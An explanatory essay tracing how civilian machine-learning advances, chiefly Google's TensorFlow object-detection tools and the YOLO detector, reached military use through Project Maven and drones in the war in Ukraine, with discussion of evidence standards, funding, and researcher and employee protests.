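# Which Civilian Machine Learning Advances Ended Up in Military Systems

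## What it takes to trace a civilian advance into a military system

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Universities and companies produce most machine learning methods, datasets and trained models, and they publish or sell them mainly for non-military purposes. But armed forces and intelligence agencies have adopted some of them. A trace is the chain of evidence that links one named civilian advance to one named military or intelligence use.

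One short chain of evidence starts with a conference paper. On June 15, 2017, Google released the TensorFlow Object Detection API, a free toolkit based on TensorFlow, its general machine learning library. The toolkit is for building object detectors, models that locate and classify the objects in an image. Huang and Rathod (2017), in *Supercharge your Computer Vision models with the TensorFlow Object Detection API*, cited a paper from that year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as the description of the system, and listed civilian products that already used it, including the NestCam home camera and Street View, where it helped read street numbers. In early December 2017, according to Allen (2017), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, the Pentagon's Project Maven gave its first algorithms for analysing drone video to intelligence analysts working against Islamic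 State. Three months later, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was providing the Defense Department with "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects. The day the story broke, Google confirmed the partnership to Vanian (2018), who reported it in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*.

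The chain from paper to program to military user has two weak links. First, Google spoke of TensorFlow APIs in general and never mentioned the Object Detection API. Assuming it meant that one is a guess, though a good one, since the toolkit is made for finding objects in images. Second, neither Google nor Allen stated that the algorithms analysts received in December contained Google's code. Maven may have had other suppliers; a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell Conger and Cameron whether Google was the only one.

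### Two meanings of "dual use"

People usually call technology of this sort "dual use", a term with two meanings that writers on AI often run together.

In export-control law, "dual use" refers to things with both civilian and military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, as EUR-Lex summarises it, explicitly includes software and technology as well as physical goods.

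Biologists use the term "dual use" differently. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, take their definition from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. The definition covers research that someone could divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, whether or not an army is involved. A National Academies document describes "dual-use research of concern" as the subset that people could directly misapply to cause a significant threat with broad consequences. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. The US government dropped it from the title of its policy in July 2026, when new rules replaced the old ones, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

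AI researchers have borrowed from both traditions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives both meanings in one sentence and treats the military one as a special case of the other. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of language-processing research, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its makers created without harmful intent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) still found no standard definition of dual use for AI.

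Military use and misuse don't always overlap. An army that schedules truck repairs with a commercial program has put it to military use, but few people would call that misuse. A fraudster who clones a voice misuses speech research without any military involvement. Tracing looks at military use because documents can establish whether an armed force used something, whereas judging whether the use did harm depends on the war and on who is judging.

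*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing disasters, describes datasets, expertise and organisational routines, as well as programs, moving in both directions between civilian and military settings.

### Training, fine-tuning and ways of releasing a model

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, inside a program that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a list of objects. During training, the program produces an output for an example, and the training software measures how far it is from the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over a great many examples. People often have to label the examples by hand first. Allen reported that people labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets.

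A pretrained model is one whose internal numbers have already been set by training, and Google's toolkit came with several. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, so the new user starts with a system that can already detect edges, shapes and common objects. Huang and Rathod ended their announcement by inviting readers to train a pet detector, and the basic procedure is the same for detecting trucks.

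Large language models also save work through reuse. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes them as models that a developer trains once and others apply widely with little further tuning. Its example is a demonstration video from the defence contractor Palantir, in which a battlefield assistant runs on a tuned version of an open twenty-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict.

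How a developer releases code or a model largely determines what evidence its users leave. Anyone can download, read and change open-source code, and an army that does so signs no contract and need not tell anyone. The same is true of open-weight models, whose trained parameters can be downloaded. The developer cannot recall them after release, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out, and others can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a military user gives up fairly little in quality by choosing one. The report's next edition found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to trace, according to IISD (2026).

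A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a partner's servers, and the customer uses it under contract. This arrangement leaves written records, and the supplier can in principle refuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had followed OpenAI and xAI in agreeing to let the US military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The public knows about these agreements but is much less likely to learn what the models do on those networks.

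### A ladder of evidence

Traces differ a good deal in strength. Four rungs, from weakest to strongest, are enough to sort them:

1. **Same general method.** A military program and a civilian paper both use, say, a neural network that detects objects. This is thin evidence, since thousands of groups share such methods and the military team may have learned this one anywhere.
2. **Named code, data or model.** The military user, or a contractor working for it, identifies the particular civilian product. A paper from an army laboratory that lists a public dataset is enough.
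3. **Contract or official statement.** The supplier or the government confirms the link.
4. **Documented operational use.** Forces or agencies use the thing in their actual work, which includes combat and interception.

The ladder applies to the named advance, not the project around it. According to Allen, Maven was in operational use by December 2017. TensorFlow is on the third rung, based on Google's statement. Taken strictly, the Object Detection API is on the first rung, because the evidence for its place in the chain is a resemblance.

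Turning a military paper into a fielded system also takes more work than it may seem from outside. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on "software-defined defence", is mostly about what engineers must add, test or harden before technology that works in civilian life can cope with an adversary trying to break it. Maven's team had to assemble its own labelled images and build its own computing clusters. Many prototypes presumably never reach the field. When a military body or contractor uses an advance in a paper or prototype, that therefore counts only as military research use, whatever the intended application.

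### What each kind of source can show

Military research papers are the most exact sources on what a system was built from, because authors are expected to state which data and code they used. A reader cannot tell from the paper alone whether any military unit ever received the result.

A contract shows who agreed to pay whom, and from when, but it may not mention the software, and subcontracting can hide the supplier altogether. A Project Maven spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the project does not name its contractors or subcontractors. After Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud computing. Someone searching public contracts for Google's name would probably have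 missed this arrangement.

Leaks fill some of these gaps. Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed that the company's business development arm expected the revenue to grow. The emails are good evidence of what Google's sales side wanted, but not of what the Pentagon later paid, and Greene's figure could have been accurate for the contract at the time. Leaks also need an insider who objects and has access, so the absence of a leak proves very little. Garcia and Katirai (2026) judge in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* that, for lack of public data, researchers often cannot trace a technology to a specific military product unless a whistleblower comes forward. They and others rely instead on indirect signs such as patents, contracts and conference sponsorship.

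Captured equipment can reveal what both buyer and seller keep secret. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published details of the parts in the V2U, an attack drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front. The drone's computer contained a Jetson Orin module from the US company Nvidia, despite sanctions and export controls. Wreckage is strong evidence that a component reached the battlefield, but weaker evidence of what software it ran, since a Jetson module can run almost any vision model and investigators would have to recover the program to identify it. Published hardware details can also conflict. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, identifies the Chinese computer that carries the module as a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025)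 identifies it as an A603, though both draw on the same agency. The agency also claims that the drone finds and selects targets by itself, but that claim comes from one side in the war.

Official statements are most useful when they admit something inconvenient. Google's confirmation that it had a military customer is credible because a company whose employees are already protesting has no obvious reason to invent one. Its assurance that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only" calls for more caution, since Google had good reason to give it and outsiders could not check it.

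### The facts to record

Comparing cases requires the same facts about each. The lag is the time from release to the first documented military use, and it is an upper bound because earlier use may be secret. If Google's March 2018 statement did cover the Object Detection API, the lag was under nine months. The stated purpose should come from what the makers wrote at release, before anyone had a reason to defend the work. Openness means which parts outsiders could get (code, data, weights, or only a hosted service). Each record should also include the funder and the rung that the evidence reaches.

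Warnings made at the time are the hardest to record fairly. Trusilo and Danks distinguish what developers could reasonably have foreseen from what they actually foresaw, and hold developers morally responsible for the former. The historical record of warnings must rely on dated documents, because nearly every military use looks predictable once it has happened.

### How civilian is "civilian"?

The funder matters because armed forces have paid for AI research from early on. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, call the US Defense Department arguably the field's first major investor. According to Garcia and Katirai, private companies have since overtaken the military as the main drivers of the research. The Defense Department still funds university research, however, and provides 42% of the research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre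 of computer science.

Such work may have a military purpose even when it is called "basic research." Widder and colleagues examined the department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. The 2024 call for one fellowship asks for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but also requires that the work relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call on laser remote sensing lists support for artillery targeting as a possible use. Calls for proposals show what the funder wanted, but they are only indirect evidence of what researchers did. A professor who wins a grant may still publish a method that most people use for civilian tasks, such as sorting photographs.

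An advance can reasonably be defined as civilian if its makers published or sold it mainly for non-military purposes, whoever funded it. A university method developed with a military grant can therefore qualify, but it is closer to the boundary than Google's toolkit, which the company built for its own products and for other researchers.

### What selected cases cannot show

A collection of military adoption cases cannot show how often civilian advances are adopted, because it includes only those that were. Suppose seven civilian advances have well-documented military uses. If researchers released 70 comparable advances in the same years, the documented share is one in ten, but if they released 70,000, it is one in ten thousand. Secret adoptions would raise the true share by an unknown amount.

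Shared features mislead for the same reason. Even if all seven advances had been openly released, that wouldn't show that openness leads to military use. If 90% of all civilian advances are open, a military choosing at random would still pick seven open ones about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Testing whether openness matters requires comparing the seven with advances that no armed force took up, but nobody writes case studies of those.

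The sample is also skewed towards more visible cases, from companies whose employees talk to reporters and wars in which one side publishes what it finds in the other's wreckage. Selected cases can still show how an advance reached a military system and how quickly, and a single well-documented one refutes the claim that such work could never reach a military user. Estimating how often this happens requires a list of papers, patents or companies compiled without knowing which of them had military ties.

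## Image recognition software and Project Maven's drone video

News reports used "Google's AI" to refer to the TensorFlow library, the Object Detection API, and unreleased custom models that Google's engineers made for the Pentagon under contract. The evidence for each is different, and using one name for all three makes it easy to overstate Google's part in Project Maven.

### How an object detector works

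A detector has to cope with an unknown number of objects in each image. Huang, Rathod and colleagues (2016), in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors*, describe the solution that the leading detectors had by then settled on. The program lays a regular grid of boxes, called anchors, over the image in several sizes and shapes. For each anchor, a neural network predicts what class of object the box contains, if any, and how far to shift and stretch the box to fit that object. During training, the software matches the anchors with boxes that people have drawn by hand and computes an error for each:

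error = α × (misplacement of the box) + β × (mistake in the class)

The misplacement term applies only to anchors that match a real object, and α and β set the weight of each kind of mistake. Training reduces the average loss over all anchors.

A Single Shot Detector, or SSD, predicts each object's class and box in one pass. Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions, typically 300, and then classifies each region and refines its box. Huang and colleagues rebuilt both designs in TensorFlow and compared them on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They used mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects, names them correctly and places the boxes tightly. The fastest model, an SSD using a small network called MobileNet, scored 18.8 out of 100. The most accurate Faster R-CNN scored 35.6 but needed nearly a second per image. SSD models were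 also very poor at finding small objects, which matters a good deal for video shot from aircraft.

Google won the 2016 COCO detection challenge with an ensemble of five Faster R-CNN models. The toolkit it released in June 2017 came out of this work and included pretrained Faster R-CNN and SSD models. Huang and Rathod recommended the SSD models with MobileNet for phones, where they could run in real time.

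### From everyday photographs to aerial video

Google had already trained its detectors in two rounds. The part of the network that extracts visual features was first trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, another large public collection, and then the whole detector was trained to find objects in COCO. Someone who wants to find vehicles from the air keeps the trained parameters, replaces the final layer, which assigns COCO's classes, with one for their own classes, and continues training on aerial frames in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles.

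Adapting a pretrained network takes far less new data than training one from scratch, because edges and textures look much the same in any photograph and the network mainly has to learn the new classes and viewpoint. Without pretraining, every parameter would start at a random value and have to be learned from the new examples. The feature network in the most accurate Google model has 54 million parameters, and with a small dataset it would tend to memorise the training images instead of learning patterns that apply to other images.

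The saving shrinks as the new images become less like the old ones. xView, a public satellite image dataset released by the Pentagon's technology outreach office, DIUx, shows how different they can be. A car in xView covers only about 13 by 7 pixels, according to *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019). The dataset has over a million labelled objects in 60 classes, but *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some classes have hundreds of thousands of examples and the rarest has fewer than 1,000. For the baseline tests in *xView* (2018), the researchers trained an SSD object detector on pieces of the large scenes, some only 300 pixels square, because shrinking a whole scene to fit the detector would have made the cars disappear.

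Drone video adds changes of altitude and camera angle. According to Allen, this is why Maven needed so many labelled images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. If Maven's developers started from pretrained models, as was standard practice, they didn't have to train a network from scratch, but they still had to pay for the labelling. Google didn't say in its public statements of March 2018 which pretrained models, if any, it had used.

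### Maven from memo to battlefield

Before Project Maven existed, its future chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, needed a demonstration for the Pentagon's leaders. A colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts this episode. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who founded the project on April 26, 2017.

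In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work assigned the team to supply "computer vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts" for drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, and to integrate them with existing military systems in 90-day sprints. He signed the memo seven weeks before Google released its toolkit, so the toolkit can't have prompted the project, though civilian research in general clearly did. At a conference that summer, Cukor called commercial computer vision "frankly … stunning" and credited researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, along with $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor also explains that the team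 would start with 38 classes of object and needed commercial partners to assemble a working system.

In December 2017, the team began running its algorithms on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days because the landscape had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as unfamiliar animals. The software drew a box around each object and tracked it, while a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur located it on a map.

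The 80% figure came with no explanation of how the team calculated it. If it was the share of boxes with the right label, it left out every object the software missed. Either way, it can't be compared with a COCO score. The article that reported it also focused on Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project and had good reason to present the trial as an early success.

Manson's sources were more critical. According to Kraus's summary, the team first deployed in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Some of them later changed their minds, notably when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half of the software's detections were still wrong. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson gave one reason: the software assessed each video frame separately,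 so its marks flickered on and off and distracted the analysts.

Government Executive placed the December trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The two accounts may describe different sites, or officials may have been vague about the place. Both accounts put Maven's detectors in the field by the end of 2017, but it is much less certain that they were useful there.

### What Google supplied

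Google told Conger and Cameron that its TensorFlow APIs were for use on unclassified data only and that the technology flagged images for people to review. An API is a set of commands through which one program uses another. TensorFlow has many, and Google did not name the Object Detection API. The company's spokeswoman was no more specific in Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. The leaked emails and work timeline that The Intercept quoted do not mention the Object Detection API either, nor does Manson's interview with Hendrix.

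The leaks showed that Google was selling much more than help with free software. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Aileen Black, a member of Google's defence sales team, put the total deal at $25–30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and barred either side from issuing press releases without the other's consent.

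In October 2017, Shanahan met 50 members of the Google team working on the project, and a group from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product. The engineers were working on detection, classification and limited tracking of objects, and on the user interface. That same month, Google sent wide-area aerial images to a crowd-work company, CrowdFlower, for labelling. The people who labelled them, some of whom earned as little as $1 an hour on such sites, didn't know that the work was for Google or the military, a company executive confirmed to The Intercept (2019). According to leaked documents, the aim was to let officials "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles.

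The Beale analysts were due to start testing Google's product in June 2018, six months after Maven's first deployment, so the algorithms used in December 2017 were probably not Google's. But Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that Google's algorithms did support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

The custom models therefore have the highest level of evidence, documented operational use, though the documentation is a journalist's interviews and not a military record. TensorFlow very probably belongs at that level too, since Google said the project was using it. The Object Detection API remains at the lowest level, even though Google's engineers had an award-winning detection program in house and would have needed a reason not to use it.

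### The protest and the AI principles

Many Google employees learned of the contract from an internal blog post by an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick people to kill, according to the AI Now Institute. In April 2018, employees gave the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition with over 3,100 signatures, according to TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones*. About a dozen people resigned. On June 1, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

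The engineers' fear was better founded than Google's assurance of "non-offensive" use. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, concludes that Cukor and the project's backers always meant to use AI for targeting people and objects, and that sorting surveillance video was only the stated aim. In 2017 Cukor said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", which did not strictly rule out software that helps people select them.

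Google also published AI principles in June 2018. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but still allowed a lot of military surveillance. The Intercept pointed out that the company never renounced all defence work.

In early 2025 Google dropped its commitment on weapons and surveillance. By then it had a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract. In 2026, while Google was negotiating over classified use of its language models, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. This time management went ahead despite the employees' objections.

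### Maven after Google

Maven kept growing as Google withdrew from the project. During 2018, its software spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. In its 2020 budget, the Pentagon requested $221 million for Maven and described software that detected, classified and tracked people, vehicles and weapons in video. In 2020, the team began training models on satellite photographs, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing how Maven could help choose targets.

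Most early users saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single display for everything and had hoped Google would build it, as a sort of Google Earth for war. After Google decided to leave, he went to the data analytics company Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. This platform brings together many kinds of data, and image recognition is only one of its functions.

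Maven's first big test was Ukraine. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven from 2022 to find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", with 267 on the busiest day. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that US forces have since used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's geospatial intelligence work in 2023. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Palantir won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands. NATO began using its own version in spring 2025.

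A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), so many of its users are presumably doing something other than looking at detections in drone video.

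The most specific figure for the effect of image recognition alone comes from an official at the geospatial agency, who told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Language models, added later, raised it again. These are one official's figures for capacity and do not show how many targets were correctly identified. Toh and Ayoub argue that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Manson also told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a drone boat could make the algorithm lose the ship it was tracking, a persistent weakness of cameras at sea.

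### Did Google's withdrawal make any difference?

One view is that Google's departure from Project Maven made very little difference. TensorFlow was public, and Google could not take it back. Its users included Airbus's space and defence business, according to Cebul's report on the Maven contract for Defense News. Other contractors were also available. Amazon already had some Maven work in September 2017, and Manson reports that Amazon and Microsoft now supply the project's algorithms. Google's models also outlasted its contract, because another company, approved by Google's internal ethics review, took over their maintenance.

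The Pentagon needed more than public code. TensorFlow was free, but the Pentagon agreed to pay Google millions of dollars for engineers, labelled images, trained models and an interface, and Google could withhold the engineers. The models also proved less durable than they looked, because in early 2020 Apple bought the company maintaining them and ended its work on Maven. Kraus doesn't name the company, but it was probably Xnor.ai, a small AI firm that Apple bought for around $200 million. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that Xnor.ai had worked on Maven with another startup, Clarifai, until the purchase.

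People inside Maven thought that the protest had delayed the project. After a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not slowed the work. This is speculation by someone with a grievance, and it can't be tested. But if the team member is even partly right about the delay, Google's withdrawal mattered. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years after Somalia, which suggests that losing a team of 50 from one of the world's strongest AI companies would have hurt the project.

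Fortune describes Google as wary of any project for the US defence industry after the protest, and the company's ban on weapons work stood for more than six years. Google's withdrawal from Maven didn't keep image recognition out of American targeting. It probably slowed the project by months, or perhaps a year or two, and it kept one very capable supplier away from weapons work until the company changed its mind.

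## The YOLO object detector and target-recognising drones in Ukraine

Joseph Redmon, the University of Washington graduate student who created the YOLO object detector, gave up computer vision research in early 2020, citing its military uses. Google could keep its engineers from working on Project Maven, but Redmon had much less to withhold because anyone could already download his program for free. Other people continued to release new versions, and a Russian attack drone reportedly runs one of them.

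### One pass over a grid

The most accurate object detectors of 2015, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposed regions of an image and then classified them. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) dropped the first step. Their neural network processes the whole image once and predicts all the bounding boxes and classes together.

The program resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object has to detect that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, each described by five numbers: two for its position, two for its width and height, and a confidence score. Each cell also predicts a probability for each of the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. The output is therefore 7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 1,470 numbers.

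The confidence score should be high only if the box contains something and fits it well:

confidence = P(object in the box) × IOU

IOU, or "intersection over union", is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. The program multiplies the confidence by the cell's probability for "bus" to get the score for a bus in that box. It then discards low-scoring boxes and duplicates.

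Most cells in a photograph contain no object, so during training the errors from empty cells would outweigh those from cells with objects. To correct for this, Redmon and colleagues multiplied errors in the position and size of boxes by 5 and halved the confidence errors for boxes with no object in them.

Their results on PASCAL VOC 2007 show both gains and losses. Accuracy is again measured as mean average precision out of 100, but PASCAL accepts looser bounding boxes than COCO does, so these scores can't be compared with those of Google's detectors.

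| Detector | Type | Accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN | Two-stage | 70.0 | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, larger network | Two-stage | 73.2 | 7 |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller network | Two-stage | 62.1 | 18 |
| YOLO | One-pass | 63.4 | 45 |
| Fast YOLO | One-pass | 52.7 | 155 |

YOLO was about ten points less accurate than the best two-stage detector but more than six times as fast. Most of its mistakes were badly placed boxes. It also did poorly on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each grid cell can predict only two boxes and one class. But Fast R-CNN reported objects where there was only background almost three times as often as YOLO did.

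YOLO also coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture. Redmon and colleagues took detectors trained on photographs and tested them on paintings by Picasso. The score for finding people fell from 59.2 to 53.3 for YOLO, and from 54.2 to 10.4 for R-CNN, an older two-stage design. Paintings aren't aerial video, but the result was encouraging for anyone who wanted to use YOLO on images unlike its training set.

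### Why speed on small hardware mattered

The 2015 YOLO paper mentions self-driving cars, robots and devices that describe a scene to their user. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds Fast R-CNN took to process one image, and about 30 centimetres in the time YOLO took.

These speeds came from a Titan X, a powerful graphics card for desktop computers. Phones and small robots have far less computing power, and *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason why researchers turned to one-pass designs. Fast YOLO reduced the computation needed by using 9 convolutional layers (the layers that pick out visual features) instead of 24. Redmon also worked on XNOR-Net, a method that reduces the numbers inside a network to single bits. His dissertation, *Practical Computer Vision* (2021), reports that this made a typical layer 58 times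 faster on an ordinary processor. However, one standard network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 69.3% to 51.2%.

Small drones have the same limits on weight and power. Military drones have another reason to process video on board, because jamming can cut the radio link to the operator but doesn't stop an onboard computer from analysing the camera's images. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a captured Russian drone with a single-board computer that cost $120 to $150, about a third of the price of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. According to the Ukrainian commander known as "Magyar", such a computer with the right software overcomes the main cause of failure, loss of control when the signal drops.

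YOLO also became better suited to aerial views. In April 2018, Redmon and Farhadi released *YOLOv3*, which predicted boxes at three scales. Its score for small objects on COCO was 18.3, up from 5.0 for the previous version. By December, *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) had compared it with Faster R-CNN for finding cars from drones.

### Navy money and a warning

The US military helped pay for YOLO. The acknowledgements in the 2015 paper list a grant from the Office of Naval Research, along with money from the National Science Foundation and an Allen Distinguished Investigator Award, but include no explanation of what the Navy hoped to get. The Navy grant makes YOLO a borderline case of a civilian advance.

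Redmon drew attention to the funding himself in *YOLOv3*, which appeared a month after the news of Google's work on Maven. The paper is written largely as a joke, but in the last section he asks what people will do with detectors now that they have them. He notes that the military pays for a lot of vision research and adds, sarcastically, that it has "never done anything horrible like killing lots of people with new technology". In a footnote, he discloses that the Office of Naval Research and Google fund him. He hopes that most users are doing things like counting zebras in a national park, but writes that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

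The warning is unusually well documented, because YOLO's creator wrote it down years before the drones appeared. But it was very general and came almost three years after the first version of YOLO.

In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He had enjoyed the work, but its military applications and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*. The subject came up because a leading conference was about to require authors to discuss their work's effects on society. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, replied that Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness instead. Others suggested he stick to medical images.

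Redmon wrote that facial recognition would not get developed if enough researchers thought about the harm it could do. One researcher leaving the field is not enough to meet that condition.

### What the withdrawal achieved

Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao published YOLOv4. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June 2020, and *YOLOX* followed in 2021. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the series, still describes YOLOv3, Redmon's last version, as the most popular.

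Redmon's departure did not slow the development of new versions or, as far as anyone can tell, the use of the old ones. He did not try to withdraw the old versions, and his 2021 dissertation still described the code as "free for any use" and gave the five commands needed to install it and run a detector.

Withholding YOLO would probably not have kept fast detectors out of military use for long. Redmon points out that other researchers developed SSD, the one-pass detector in Google's toolkit, at the same time. YOLOv2 and a successor to SSD came out within a month of each other, and both teams had come up with the same method of choosing box shapes. Redmon's work added some accuracy and speed, and it was also convenient. His software needed no other libraries, while he complained that the instructions for installing TensorFlow began with five paragraphs about the pitfalls of setting it up.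 Without the easiest detector to install, some small teams might have started later.

Redmon's departure is a flawed natural experiment because there is no second YOLO whose author stayed, and he left after the project had already attracted a large community. His decision may also have persuaded others to avoid certain work, which would leave few records. But armed forces almost certainly did not lose access to anything when he left.

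Apple's purchase of Xnor.ai the same winter had a more direct effect, because Apple controlled the people doing the startup's Maven work and could stop it, as Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*. Redmon's adviser, Ali Farhadi, had co-founded Xnor.ai, which grew out of XNOR-Net. It isn't publicly known which detector Xnor.ai used for Maven, so this episode doesn't show that the project used YOLO or XNOR-Net.

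### What captured drones reveal about their software

Engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have strong reasons to use free vision software. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source tools and existing computer vision models. This is cheap and quick, which matters for a drone that will fly once. They train small models on small datasets so the software can run on inexpensive chips.

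YOLO fits this description, but so do many other detectors, so the interviews are evidence only of a shared general method, the lowest rung of the evidence ladder. Ukrainian firms also encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which hides its origins from everyone else too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took apart an American-made drone and got the hardware but not the software that makes it work.

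Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson computers in several Russian drones, including the V2U. In June 2025, Ukrainian forces in Sumy region shot down a drone from a new series of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136. It had a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera, according to *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025). The Lancet-3, an attack drone made by the Russian company ZALA Aero, also carries a Jetson module. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor who broke export controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*).

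Finding a Jetson board in a drone does not identify the software on it, which may not even recognise targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the V2U could be using its camera and computer to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, the Lancet-3 uses Nvidia software too, but this hardly narrows down which model it runs, since Nvidia's tools can run models from almost any source.

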